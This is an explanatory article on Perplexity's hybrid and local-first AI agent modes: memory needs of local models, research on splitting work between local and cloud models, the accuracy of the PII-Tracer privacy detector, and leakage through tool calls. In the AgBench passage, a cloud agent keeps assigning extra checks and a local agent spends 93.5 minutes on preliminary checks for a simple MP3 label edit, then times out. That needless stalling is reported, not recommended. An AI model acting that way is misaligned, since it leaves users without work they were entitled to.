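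Routing by difficulty could have saved a lot of computing. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Stanford researchers Saad-Falcon and Narayan, describes how their group ran more than a million queries through over 20 local models. For 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions, at least one of the models could answer correctly. Sending the easier queries to local models cut energy, computing and cost by 60–80% compared with a cloud-only system. But each of those queries needed only one answer, while an agent's task can involve dozens of dependent steps, and one bad local answer can spoil the ones that follow.

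### The local models and their memory

Hybrid compute splits a task by step, and each model runs entirely on the Mac or entirely in the cloud. Perplexity's local model can therefore finish its step without help from the server. Engineers can instead split a single model by layer (one stage of its calculations), with some layers on the device and the rest on a server, but then both machines have to work on every word the model produces.

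Reports differ on which local models Perplexity offered at launch. Nuñez, MacTech and Voorhees list three: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, and Perplexity's further-trained version of the Qwen model, which it recommended. But Hall quotes website instructions to download "PPLX Qwen 3.8 27B".

The number of reports behind the first list is weak evidence for it, because they rely on the same briefing and fact sheet, but other evidence supports the list. According to Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open-Sources Lily Inference Engine*, Perplexity built Lily, the engine for hybrid compute's local side, specifically for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Evidence also supports the 27-billion-parameter model, since Perplexity had demonstrated one of that size on Portable Computer in August. More models were also promised in the fact sheet. Most likely Perplexity offered both sizes, and the briefing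 list was incomplete or already out of date.

The difference in size helps explain why Perplexity requires at least 24 gigabytes of memory and recommends 32. Models often use 16 bits for each parameter, but developers can round the values to about 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Eight bits make a byte, so 27 billion parameters at 4 bits take 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Left on a 24 GB Mac | Left on a 32 GB Mac |
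|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 10.5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| 35 billion parameters | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 14.5 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger. One 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B takes about 14.57 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6-27B-Q4-MTPLX*. In *How to Run Qwen3.6-35B on Your Mac at 77 tok/s*, the developer oreocato reports about 20 gigabytes for the 35-billion-parameter model.

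The remaining memory has to hold macOS, any open apps and the model's cache, which stores calculations about the text processed so far and grows with the text's length. In oreocato's setup, which allowed for very long documents, the cache took another 12 gigabytes, and the guide calls for a Mac with 48 gigabytes. According to Nous Research's *Run Local LLMs on Mac*, compression reduces the cache for a long text from about 16 gigabytes to 4–5 gigabytes for a model with 9 billion parameters. Nous Research still advises at least 32 gigabytes of memory for models with 27 or 35 billion parameters.

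A 24-gigabyte Mac can therefore run the smaller Qwen model if the documents are short and few other apps are open. On a 16-gigabyte Mac, the model would leave only 2.5 gigabytes for everything else. Gemma 4 E4B needs far less memory, but Perplexity excludes 16-gigabyte Macs from the feature altogether.

Qwen3.6 35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a model with many specialized parts that uses only a few of them at a time. The "A3B" in its name means that about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token. It runs much faster than a model that uses all 35 billion every time, but it takes just as much memory because it may use different parts for the next token. The 27-billion-parameter model has no such suffix in its name, which suggests that it uses all its parameters for every token. If so, it needs less memory than the 35-billion model but does about nine times as much calculation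 per token.

Perplexity's engine, Lily, makes the larger model even faster. In Perplexity's tests, Lily processed input 1.23 times as fast as MLX-LM, which runs language models using Apple's MLX framework, and produced output 1.35 times as fast. Perplexity used an M5 Max with 128 gigabytes of memory, so a Mac mini will run the model more slowly.

Reporters at the briefing asked whether companies would object to running a Chinese model on their machines. Staff replied that the data stays on the computer and never goes to a provider in another country. That addresses where data goes, but companies may also worry about how the model behaves. Alibaba trained the original model, and a flaw from that training would remain when it runs on a Mac.

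### Accuracy, speed and cost

Staff told Engadget that work done entirely by frontier models is "almost always" better, but gave no test results. The best independent evidence comes from research on similar designs.

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman et al., 2025) studies how a local and a cloud model can share work on long documents. The cloud model, which never reads the whole document, writes a short program that runs on the user's machine. The program cuts the document into pieces and creates a small job for each one, such as "find the total revenue for 2015". The local model does the jobs in parallel and skips those whose piece contains no answer. The cloud model then combines the answers or requests another round of jobs.

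The researchers, most of them at Stanford, tested this on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, using GPT-4o in the cloud and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the device.

| Setup | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Cloud model assigns small jobs to the local model | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| The two models chat freely | 63.0% | $0.008 |
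| Local model alone | 44.4% | None |

Dividing the work into small jobs kept almost all the accuracy at 18% of the cost. Free-form chat was cheaper but less accurate, because small models struggled with long texts and multi-part instructions. Hybrid compute can probably benefit in the same way if its orchestrator gives the local model narrow jobs. "Find the price of each fertilizer in this list" is a safer job for a small model than "analyze our pricing". The models in the study are now old, and the cost figures exclude hardware and electricity.

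*OpenJarvis*, a later Stanford paper on agents (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026), reports that replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with the local model Qwen3.5-9B in agents such as OpenClaw lowered accuracy by 25–39 percentage points. Rewriting the prompts recovered only about 5 points. The researchers then used a frontier model to analyze the local agent's failures and propose changes to its prompts, tools, settings and the local model itself. They kept a change only if it improved results on separate test examples. Across eight benchmarks, the tuned local systems came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average, and they matched or beat it on four.

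This supports Perplexity's decision to train a Qwen model specifically for Computer. It doesn't show how well that training worked, and the tuning in OpenJarvis changed much more than just the model. The tuning also reduces privacy if it uses real tasks, because a cloud model has to read records of what the local agent did.

*AgBench*, a 2026 paper by Han, Saikumar and colleagues at the University of St Andrews and Zhejiang University of Technology, is less encouraging. It compares four ways of running an agent on 60 tasks, including office work, file analysis and programming. In one design, which closely resembles hybrid compute, a lead cloud agent delegates work to a local one. The local model was Qwen3.8-27B, the same size and generation as the one on Perplexity's website but without Perplexity's training. The table shows results for a compact AMD computer and a PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090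 graphics card, each running one task at a time. For each machine, the times cover only tasks that all four designs completed.

| Design | Tasks completed, Nvidia / AMD | Average minutes, Nvidia / AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 50 / 47 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Local agent leads and consults the cloud | 44 / 44 | 6.8 / 17.3 |
| Cloud agent leads and delegates | 39 / 39 | 15.8 / 34.1 |
| Local only | 35 / 31 | 7.0 / 15.2 |

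The cloud-led design did better than a local agent alone but was the slowest of the four. Its cloud agent kept assigning extra checks and then waited for the slower local model. In one task, which only required editing an MP3 file's labels, the local agent spent 93.5 minutes on preliminary checks before it ran out of time. Perplexity's orchestrator may delegate more sensibly, and its leading models are stronger than the DeepSeek V4 Flash model used in the test.

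The hybrid designs in AgBench also didn't always cost less than the cloud alone. Their cloud agents still had to process the task's context and the local agent's reports. In Minions, most of the saving came from not sending the document to the cloud model. Perplexity charges no credits for local steps, but it does for cloud planning and research. A task with a few private steps and a lot of web research will therefore cost nearly as much as running it all in the cloud.

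### What the cloud planner still learns

The orchestrator receives the request, except for any details the app has masked, and creates the plan. Both can reveal sensitive information even without names. In Perplexity's demonstration for lawyers, the agent compared privileged case files with public case law and sent out only anonymized legal questions. Those questions can still show which argument the lawyer is considering. File names could also leak information. If the orchestrator has to choose between files, a name like "Layoffs 2027.xlsx" could reveal that layoffs are being considered, even if the contents stay on the Mac.

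It is less clear whether the local model's results reach the cloud. Staff said of the private portion of a task, "None of those tokens go to the cloud." If that includes the output, the orchestrator can't use the local model's results to plan the next step. But the Privacy Gate checks tool outputs and logs on their way to the cloud, which suggests that some results are sent there.

A result can reveal the data used to produce it. Suppose the garden shop sells a bag of fertilizer for $20, and the local model reports that the profit margin is 40% of the price. The orchestrator can work out that the shop paid $12. The report contains no personal information, so there is no obvious reason the gate would stop it. In Minions, each local answer comes with an explanation and a citation from the document, which makes it easier to check but also sends more of the document to the cloud. The Minions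 study explicitly excluded privacy.

Han and Saikumar identified 527 sensitive items in their tasks, including credentials, personal records and business secrets, and searched for them in everything the cloud agents received. When the cloud agent worked alone, it received 76% of the items. When it led and delegated work to a local agent, it still received 71% on the Nvidia machine and 67% on the AMD one, because it kept receiving files and reports. When the local agent led, the share fell to 22% and 13%, respectively.

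The test had no equivalent of the Privacy Gate, so these figures don't measure how much Perplexity's system leaks. They do show that delegating work to a local model gives little protection if the cloud agent remains in charge and nothing filters what it receives. In hybrid compute, most of the protection has to come from the gate, the orchestrator's instructions about what to keep local, and the user's choices.

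Business customers' administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organization and see a record of what leaves each device. Perplexity has not announced an equivalent record for individual subscribers.

Another approach is to protect the data after it reaches the cloud. Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe a version of Minions that runs the cloud model in a secure area of an Nvidia H100 chip, so that even the server's administrators can't read the text. Perplexity hasn't announced anything similar for hybrid compute.

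## How well the on-device detector finds private information

When a task sends text to the cloud, the Privacy Gate can protect only the private information that its detector, PII-Tracer, finds. In Perplexity's own tests, PII-Tracer missed a substantial share of the private information. Nuñez described hybrid compute as keeping sensitive data on the Mac "so it never leaves the device", which can be true of a file that only the local model reads.

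### How PII-Tracer labels text

PII-Tracer has about 600 million parameters, far fewer than the local models that do the agent's work. It gives each token in a passage one of 37 labels and doesn't write any text. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, *pplx-pii-masking*, lists nine types of private information: names, account numbers, web addresses, dates, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, secrets (probably passwords and access keys) and a category for anything else.

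Each type has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of an item and for an item only one token long. That makes 36, and the last label is for ordinary text. In the example below, each word counts as one token, although the model would probably split the phone number into several.

| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Call | Ordinary text |
| Ana | Name, beginning |
| Maria | Name, middle |
| Lopez | Name, end |
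| on | Ordinary text |
| 555-0123 | Phone number, single token |

Software can then replace the name and number with placeholders. Perplexity's sample code seems to use the same placeholder for every person, so the Mac app needs another way to tell two customers apart and restore the right name for each.

Perplexity built the detector, PII-Tracer, from Qwen3, a family of models that normally generate text. These models process each word using only the words before it, because the later ones don't exist yet. Perplexity changed this so that PII-Tracer uses the words on both sides. In "April owes us $40", only the words after "April" show that it's a person and not a month.

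A separate step, the decoder, makes sure the labels fit together. Suppose the text contains "Ana Maria Lopez", and the model gives "Ana" a 90% chance of beginning a name and "Lopez" a 90% chance of ending one, with a 10% chance that each is ordinary text. It gives "Maria" a 40% chance of being the middle of a name and a 60% chance of being ordinary text. Choosing the most likely label for each word would put ordinary text in the middle of a name, which isn't valid. The decoder instead compares whole sequences by multiplying the probabilities of their labels. Labeling all three words as one name scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324, while labeling them all as ordinary text scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006, so the decoder picks the full name. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best valid sequence without checking every possible one.

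PII-Tracer can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words. A long contract doesn't fit.

### The PII-TRACE benchmark

Perplexity tested the detector on its own benchmark, PII-TRACE, which has 13,148 synthetic conversations in 13 languages. The company based them on real users' requests, so they should resemble what the gate has to check without exposing any customer's details. But they may still be tidier than real conversations, with fewer misspelled names and badly pasted tables.

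Most of the scores use two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the private text that the detector finds, and precision is the share of the text it flags that is private. F1 combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high. Character F1 counts individual characters, so a detector that flags only "Maria" in "Maria Lopez" gets partial credit.

PII-TRACE also scores identifiers that appear more than once, and gives credit only if the detector finds every mention. For example, a conversation about a late payment might name the customer six times across the first message, a pasted email and the draft reply. If the detector masks five of those mentions, it scores 83% when each is counted separately, but the name still reaches the cloud model.

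### The results

PII-Tracer, a small model trained specifically to detect private information, had the highest character F1 of the 12 systems Perplexity compared, at 0.629. It found every mention of 79.4% of the recurring identifiers, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model, did so for 57.0%. PII-Tracer can run on the Mac, so it can check text for private information without sending the text to a server.

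An F1 of 0.629 is still low. Perplexity reported an overall recall of 0.830. If both figures count characters in the same test, precision was about 0.51, so around half of what the detector flagged was not private by the benchmark's definition. False alarms make the agent less useful, though they don't expose anything. For example, if the gate masks the dates of a competitor's sale, the cloud model can't tell the garden shop's owner when the sale ends. Frequent warnings could also add to approval fatigue.

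The benchmark can't show how often this would happen in everyday use. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) comes closer, but it tests detectors from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Fastino, not PII-Tracer. Because detectors that do well on benchmarks can still flag a lot of harmless text, the researchers first adjusted each one until it raised a false alarm in no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of information. They then measured how much private information it found.

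First place on a company's own benchmark is also weak evidence that its detector is the best. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, reported in December that Opami, a company in Lisbon, came first on its own benchmark too. Its model missed 8.3% of private data, while Google's tool missed 59.5%. Perplexity and Opami may both have measured accurately, but a company that designs the test chooses what counts as private and can train its detector on the same definitions.

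The same model can score very differently on different tests. On its page for the Mac version of the detector, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, Perplexity gives a character F1 of 0.95 on ai4privacy, an outside dataset, but only 0.53 on v3, an internal benchmark. Jha (2026) argues in *PIIBench* that this is a general problem, because researchers have tested detectors on separate collections of text with incompatible labels. Jha combined ten of these collections into one benchmark with 48 types of private information and found it much harder for existing detectors than any single collection.

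### The version anyone can download

Perplexity has released the detector's weights (its trained parameters), so outsiders can run it on their own text. It doesn't appear to have released PII-TRACE, which means nobody else can check the ranking of the 12 systems.

Perplexity recommends a Mac version of the detector that stores most parameters in 8 bits each and takes up 779 megabytes. This compression barely reduces accuracy. Compressing to 4 bits makes the detector unusable, although 4 bits usually works for the larger models that do the agent's local work.

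The Mac version's scores are worse than those from PII-TRACE. On the v3 benchmark, the Mac version had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.41, so for every 75 private characters it caught, it missed 25 and wrongly flagged about 108 that weren't private.

The v3 benchmark and PII-TRACE are close in size, with 13,479 documents and 13,148 conversations, so they may be two versions of the same test. The model may have changed too, since the Mac version's name includes what looks like a date, June 8, 2026. Perplexity hasn't explained the difference or said which version its app uses. Until it does, 0.629 is best read as PII-Tracer's test score, not as a score for the gate that customers have.

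### Long texts and overlapping windows

On texts of 10,000 characters or more, PII-Tracer's recall fell to 0.687, so it missed almost a third of the private text. This is probably due in part to the 4,096-token limit (roughly 16,000 characters in English), because anything past the limit needs a second pass.

The obvious solution is to cut a long text into pieces, or windows, but a cut can fall in the middle of a name or separate it from the words that identify it as one. Overlapping the windows avoids this. With an overlap of 1,000 tokens, for example, a document of 10,000 tokens needs three windows:

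| Window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 1 to 4,096 |
| Second | 3,097 to 7,192 |
| Third | 6,193 to 10,000 |

If the windows overlap, a name cut off at token 4,096 appears whole in the second window. The detector then has to process 12,000 tokens instead of 10,000, a modest amount of extra computation for a model this small.

Overlapping windows raised overall recall from 0.830 to 0.965, and the share of recurring identifiers with every mention found from 79.4% to 95.4%. The recall figures cover the whole benchmark, although at least one report presented the gain as applying only to long texts. More windows also give the detector more chances to flag harmless text, so the gain in recall may come with some loss of precision.

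It is not known whether the Mac app uses overlapping windows. Perplexity doesn't mention them on either of its model pages, and the steps it lists there for running the detector don't include splitting up the text, though the app could do this separately. For users with long documents, this may be the most important detail Perplexity has left out.

Privacy Filter, a similar detector that OpenAI released in April 2026, can process 128,000 tokens at once, so it rarely has to split a document. It still scored below PII-Tracer on Perplexity's benchmark, so its long window didn't make up for its other weaknesses.

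### A document with ten names

Suppose the shop owner asks for a summary of a long email thread that mentions ten customers several times each. If a failure on one customer doesn't change the chance of a failure on another, the chance that the detector fully covers all ten is its success rate raised to the tenth power. For PII-Tracer without overlapping windows, that is 0.794¹⁰, or about 10%.

| | Each identifier fully covered | All ten fully covered | Average number exposed at least once |
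|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Tracer | 79.4% | 10% | 2.1 |
| PII-Tracer with overlapping windows | 95.4% | 62% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 0.4% | 4.3 |

The detector's errors probably aren't independent. A badly formatted email thread is likely to cause several misses at once, while a clean one may cause none. If so, more documents would be fully covered than the table suggests, but the rest would each expose more customers. The average number of customers exposed per document would stay the same.

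Missing one mention of a name can expose the person even if every other mention is replaced. If the cloud model receives a thread that calls a customer PERSON_3, but one email still calls her Maria Lopez, it can connect her name to everything else the thread says about PERSON_3. The app could prevent many such leaks by searching the text for exact copies of any name the detector has found at least once, though that would miss nicknames and misspellings. Perplexity hasn't said whether the app does this search, so the owner's review of the files before the task starts is an important backup.

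### Tool outputs and screenshots

The gate also covers tool outputs, memory and logs, but PII-TRACE contains only conversations, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the detector works on these other kinds of text. For example, a row from a customer database might read "LOPEZ M; 4471; OVERDUE", with no surrounding sentence to show that 4471 is an account number.

screenpipe's *pii redactor* is a detector built for this kind of text, including what an agent reads while it operates a computer. The company reports that such text is short, gives little context and is full of identifiers that detectors trained on chat-style writing miss. It sells commercial licenses for its detector, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the explanation is plausible.

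Images are even harder to check because PII-Tracer accepts only text. The app would first have to extract the words from a screenshot and then cover the right parts of the picture. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) describes a research system that does something similar for agents that work through the screen. It notes where each private detail appears, in the user's instruction or on the screen, and keeps a record on the user's side that links different appearances of the same address or name. It is unclear whether Perplexity's gate checks screenshots. Comet Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, so an agent that uses the browser could expose a bank balance that the gate would have detected in a text file.

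### Secrets without names

Some of the most sensitive text contains no personal information for PII-Tracer to find. "We're buying our biggest competitor and closing half its stores" has no name, number or address, so even a perfect detector would label every word as ordinary text, and the gate would have nothing to mask. The same is true of an unpublished recipe, a legal strategy or the garden shop's profit margins.

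PII-Tracer also outputs a single score for how sensitive the whole conversation is, which might help. Perplexity hasn't published how accurate this score is, what counts as sensitive, or whether the app uses it. The score is based on an average over all the tokens, so one confidential sentence in a long, harmless document may have little effect on it. For now, it is safer for an owner with a secret of this kind to keep the file on the Mac than to rely on the gate to detect it.

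### What an agent's tool calls reveal

Even if the gate removed every identifier, the agent's actions could still reveal something about the user. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an observer could learn from an agent's tool calls alone. They invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each, such as citizenship, religion and email address, and had an agent carry out four tasks for each person, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The agent made 67,950 calls to real tools. The researchers kept identifiers out of the tasks, so a detector like PII-Tracer would probably have found little to mask.

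They then gave a language model the record of the calls, without the conversation, and asked it to guess all 17 attributes.

| What the observer sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 18.0% |
| Calls to one tool provider | 24.2% |
| All calls in one task | 26.3% |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.8% |

The model did moderately better than blind guessing, and the calls almost never revealed exact identifiers. Out of 16,000 attempts, it got 34 names and one phone number right, and no email addresses or government IDs. It did much better on broad traits, guessing citizenship correctly 58% of the time and religion 50%, although some of those guesses would have been right by chance. Running the attack on all 4,000 tasks with the default model cost about $46, or just over a cent each.

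The information came mostly from what the agent sent to the tools. The model guessed less accurately when given only the tools' names and the order of the calls than when given nothing. Its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 27.7% when it was also given the search terms, locations and budgets in the agent's requests.

In hybrid compute, web research still runs in the cloud, so Perplexity is in a position like that of the study's observer who sees all the calls. Unlike that observer, Perplexity can also see the user's requests, at least in masked form. If the garden shop's agent looks up commercial rents in another town, then local wages, then the rules for ending a lease, Perplexity could infer that the owner is thinking of moving, even though her files never left the Mac.

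The study used synthetic people, and real users may leave weaker or stronger clues. Duan and colleagues suggest making queries vaguer, sending less content to each tool and keeping sessions with different services separate, but they haven't tested these measures.

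## Running the whole agent on the user's own machine

In hybrid compute, a cloud model plans the task and gives the private steps to the Mac. Perplexity has also built the opposite arrangement, in which an agent on the user's machine plans the task and uses a cloud model only with permission. Portable Computer, released in August 2026 for Linux machines with Nvidia chips, works this way, as does the local-first mode that came to the Mac in October. According to Voorhees, Mac users now choose in the app whether a task starts in the cloud or on their own machine.

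### The parts that moved

People could already run open models on their own computers. To turn one into an agent, they also had to set up an inference engine, a sandbox, connectors and a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Portable Computer installs all of these together. *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac* describes a similar approach by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. JetBrains chose and tuned a model for its local coding agent because setting one up by hand took too much work.

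Perplexity lists six parts of the agent that run on the device: an orchestrator, which directs the whole task, and the first five parts in the table below. The sandbox runs there too. The explanations of the planner, tool router, scheduler and task queue follow ZimaSpace's *What Is Perplexity Portable Computer?*, a blog post from a hardware seller. In the examples, the garden shop's owner wants a monthly list of unpaid invoices.

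| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the job into steps | Find the invoices, match them to payments, list the rest |
| Tool router | Decides whether a step needs files, search, code or a connector | Uses a script to match invoices to payments |
| Scheduler | Decides when jobs run | Starts the job on the first of the month |
| Task queue | Stores unfinished work so that it can continue later | Keeps the remaining invoices waiting while the agent retries a damaged file |
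| Search index | Finds text without opening every file | Finds the files that mention a customer |
| Sandbox | Limits what code and tools can reach | Keeps the script out of unrelated folders |

This list describes Portable Computer. Hall reports that planning, reasoning and file processing can all happen on the Mac itself, so local-first mode probably has most of the same parts.

Moving the sandbox to the user's machine means that untested, possibly faulty code runs on the same machine that holds their files. Nuñez reports that Portable Computer's harness shuts down if the sandbox is unavailable, while open-source harnesses by default run commands with all the user's permissions. The software also blocks unauthorized network connections, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026). That makes data theft harder but doesn't protect the files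 from damage. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* asks for more detail about what the sandboxed agent can access and how the user controls it.

### Fitting the agent to a small model

Perplexity couldn't simply copy its cloud harness to a desktop machine, because most harnesses are built for a frontier model that can handle very long inputs and dozens of tools. Portable Computer's standard model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, officially accepts about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that its performance began to decline beyond 100,000, or roughly 75,000 words.

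The company therefore gave the model short instructions and a few core tools. For particular kinds of work, the harness loads "skills", which are packages of further instructions, and then removes them. Many connectors use MCP, a standard for linking models to outside services, and their descriptions take up a lot of the model's input. So Perplexity turned popular ones, such as those for Gmail and GitHub, into compact command-line tools.

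When the input still grows too long, the software summarizes it to bring it below 100,000 tokens. A year of invoices could reach that length, and the summary might drop an amount that the agent needs later. The agent can reopen the invoice, but only if the summary indicates that the amount is missing.

Nuñez describes the system's self-checks as monitoring the health of a task, while SiliconANGLE says they verify the accuracy of responses. A health check might catch an agent that keeps repeating a failed command, but it wouldn't catch a wrong total.

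### A request for outside help

Suppose the owner asks the local agent why the sales in her spreadsheet never match the deposits on her bank statements. The agent reads both files and finds that the difference changes every month, but it can't find the cause.

The software detects when a step is too hard, so the owner doesn't have to write rules for this. This detection depends on the small model running into visible trouble. If the model had produced a plausible but wrong explanation, it might never have triggered a request for help.

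Next, the app asks the owner whether it may send this step to a cloud model. It is unclear whether she sees the exact text or only a description, which wouldn't be enough for her to judge what she is disclosing. According to Vellum, which sells software for building AI agents, Portable Computer also checks the text for personal information and blocks anything it flags. The check can miss personal information, as Perplexity's own detector does in tests.

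The local agent sends the cloud model text about the problem, not the full documents. In this case, it might write that recorded sales exceed deposits by a different amount each month and ask for likely causes. The cloud model could suggest looking for card fees, refunds, and sales whose payment arrives the following month. The local agent then checks each idea against the files and finds that card payments from the last days of a month reach the bank the next month.

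The cloud model only gives advice and has no tools, because giving it tools would defeat the purpose of the design. If it could open files, the contents of each one would go to a server, and an owner who approved one question would also be letting the model read any file it selected as relevant. Keeping the tools local also prevents a bad suggestion from changing a file unless the local agent acts on it.

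The drawback is that the cloud adviser receives only what the small local model sends it. If the local agent misreads a column in the spreadsheet, the cloud model will give sensible advice about the wrong problem. Even a short question can reveal something, as happened in the AgBench test when a local agent led the work.

### What the local model loses, and what advice restores

Perplexity used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work by typing commands, to measure how much ability the agent loses when it runs entirely on the user's machine. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task consists of an instruction, a prepared computer environment and a test script. The agent has to work out the steps itself. For example, a task might ask the agent to repair a broken program, and the script would then check whether the program runs.

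| Setup | Tasks completed | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Local Qwen model alone | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Local Qwen model, advised by Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | 17.6% |

Advice from Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's frontier models, raised the local model's score by 13.4 percentage points, closing about 59% of the 22.8-point gap. Even with this advice, the local model failed about one task in four.

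Perplexity ran this comparison itself. Its score for Opus 5 is at least plausible, since the top entry on the public Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, has 83.4%. The harness also affects the score, as GPT-5.5 gets only 78.2% in Terminus 2. If Perplexity ran Opus 5 in a harness designed for small models, another harness might have raised its score and widened the gap. The margins of error on the leaderboard are about two points, much too small to explain the differences in the table.

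Other evidence suggests that advice from a stronger model does help. Agent Community's newsletter *The Era of Hierarchical Autonomy* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for a similar arrangement between Anthropic's own models. With advice from Opus, the small model Haiku went from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The mid-sized Sonnet gained only 2.7 points on a programming test. The benchmarks differ, but it makes sense that a weaker model would gain more.

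AgBench, a check from outside the companies that sell these systems, used the same Qwen 3.8 27B model without Perplexity's harness. Letting the local agent consult a cloud model closed 60% of the gap in completed tasks on the Nvidia machine, almost the same share as in Perplexity's test, and 81% on the AMD machine. But the cloud model in AgBench was weaker than Opus 5, which made the gap easier to close.

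Frontier models may have a larger advantage on harder work. The best model completed 34.4% of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, while GLM 5.2, an open model larger than the one Perplexity runs locally, completed 5.1%.

### What the benchmark leaves out of office work

A test script can confirm that a program runs, but not that a letter to an angry customer has the right tone. Terminal-Bench gives precise instructions, while an owner who asks for "a summary of the quarter" leaves the agent to guess which figures she cares about. Terminal-Bench also doesn't require the agent to operate Mac apps through their windows.

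Presumably, the benchmark also let the local model send questions without anyone's approval, and its tasks contained no secrets for a filter to remove. If the agent needs approval to ask for help while the owner is asleep, it has to wait or continue without advice. If the filter removes details that matter, the advice may be less useful.

A second Perplexity benchmark, the Local Knowledge Work Bench, is closer to office work, with 53 tasks in research, financial analysis and document creation. TechSpot reports the results for Portable Computer and two other harnesses, Pi and Hermes, and Vellum says all three ran the same model. TechSpot also reports scores on BrowseComp and on ParseBench-100, a test of extracting information from documents.

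| Benchmark | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

These results, especially those from the two benchmarks Perplexity didn't create, support its case for designing the harness around a small model. On Perplexity's own test, the lead over Pi was fewer than three tasks. PPLX 27B, the version of the Qwen model that Perplexity trained further, scored 85.4% on that test but used 30% more tokens.

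The published results compare one local harness with another, so they don't show how much better a frontier model would have done on the same office tasks. According to Vellum, Perplexity plans to release the benchmark, which would let others make that comparison.

The August scores from all of these tests also may not apply to the October release on the Mac. Portable Computer launched with Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B, but Voorhees reports that local-first mode uses Qwen 3.6 or a further-trained Qwen called PPLX Pro.

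Launch coverage does little to settle this, because reporters mostly described demonstrations and repeated Perplexity's figures. HotHardware, for example, published *Perplexity Portable Computer Turns NVIDIA DGX Spark Into An Out-Of-The-Box Local AI* before testing the software.

### Hardware, speed and cost

HotHardware lists three graphics cards that meet Portable Computer's 24-gigabyte memory minimum. The GeForce RTX 3090 and 4090 have exactly 24 gigabytes, and the 5090 has 32. The DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes, and Nvidia lists it at $4,699 with 4 terabytes of storage. Windows was still "coming soon" in early September, according to NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026).

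The 36 gigabytes of memory for local-first mode is a recommendation, although Bonifacic (2026) makes it sound like a minimum in *Perplexity makes it easier to run AI workflows*. A Mac needs more memory than a graphics card because macOS and every open app share it with the model. The recommendation is also higher than the 32 gigabytes for hybrid compute, probably because the local model has to keep track of a whole task instead of one step.

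A computer with more memory doesn't always run the model faster. HotHardware estimates that a model like Qwen 3.8 27B, which uses all its parameters for every token, produces about 12 tokens a second on the DGX Spark. NVIDIA measured 131 tokens a second for that model on an RTX 5090, using compressed parameters and a technique that predicts several tokens at once. At those speeds, a 600-word letter takes over a minute on the DGX Spark and about six seconds on the RTX 5090. But a 24-gigabyte card has little room for long documents once the model is loaded. Depending on the software, whatever doesn't fit goes into the computer's slower main memory, or the model doesn't run.

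Running the agent this way can save money because local steps use no Perplexity credits. On a coding benchmark, Perplexity estimated that the local model with Opus 5 as adviser would cost $0.415 per task, compared with $0.65 for Opus 5 throughout, a saving of 23.5 cents, or 36%. Someone who bought a DGX Spark for this would have to run about 20,000 such tasks to recover its price, not counting electricity. The case for saving money is stronger for people who already own a suitable machine or who can do most of their work without the adviser.

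### What works without the internet

Once the model is on the Mac, the agent can work offline with local files and supported apps, which Hall says include Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers. The shop's owner, on a train without internet, could ask it to find unpaid invoices, update a spreadsheet and draft reminders in Mail. The reminders couldn't be sent until the Mac reconnected, and the agent couldn't open files that iCloud keeps only on Apple's servers to save space.

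Web searches, online apps and advice from cloud models all need an internet connection. Without one, her comparison with other garden shops would stop when the agent tried to look up their prices. A request from her phone also has to reach the Mac over some network.

A local task can still search the web when the machine is online, but doing so sends the search terms off the machine. SiliconANGLE reports that Portable Computer asks before it sends data to external tools. It is unclear whether the owner must approve each search or can approve the whole task once. Approving each search would interrupt a long research job dozens of times, but with a single approval, the owner would not review later searches before they were sent.

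### The three arrangements compared

The original design remains the simplest choice for work that involves nothing confidential, such as MacRumors' example of a downloads folder. Hybrid compute is for tasks that need both strong research and private files. Cult of Mac describes an advertising agency that researches audience trends in the cloud, then checks unreleased designs against that research on its own machine. Local-first mode fits routine work on files that the user doesn't want a cloud model to read.

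| | Original design | Hybrid compute | Local-first mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where planning happens | Cloud | Cloud | User's machine |
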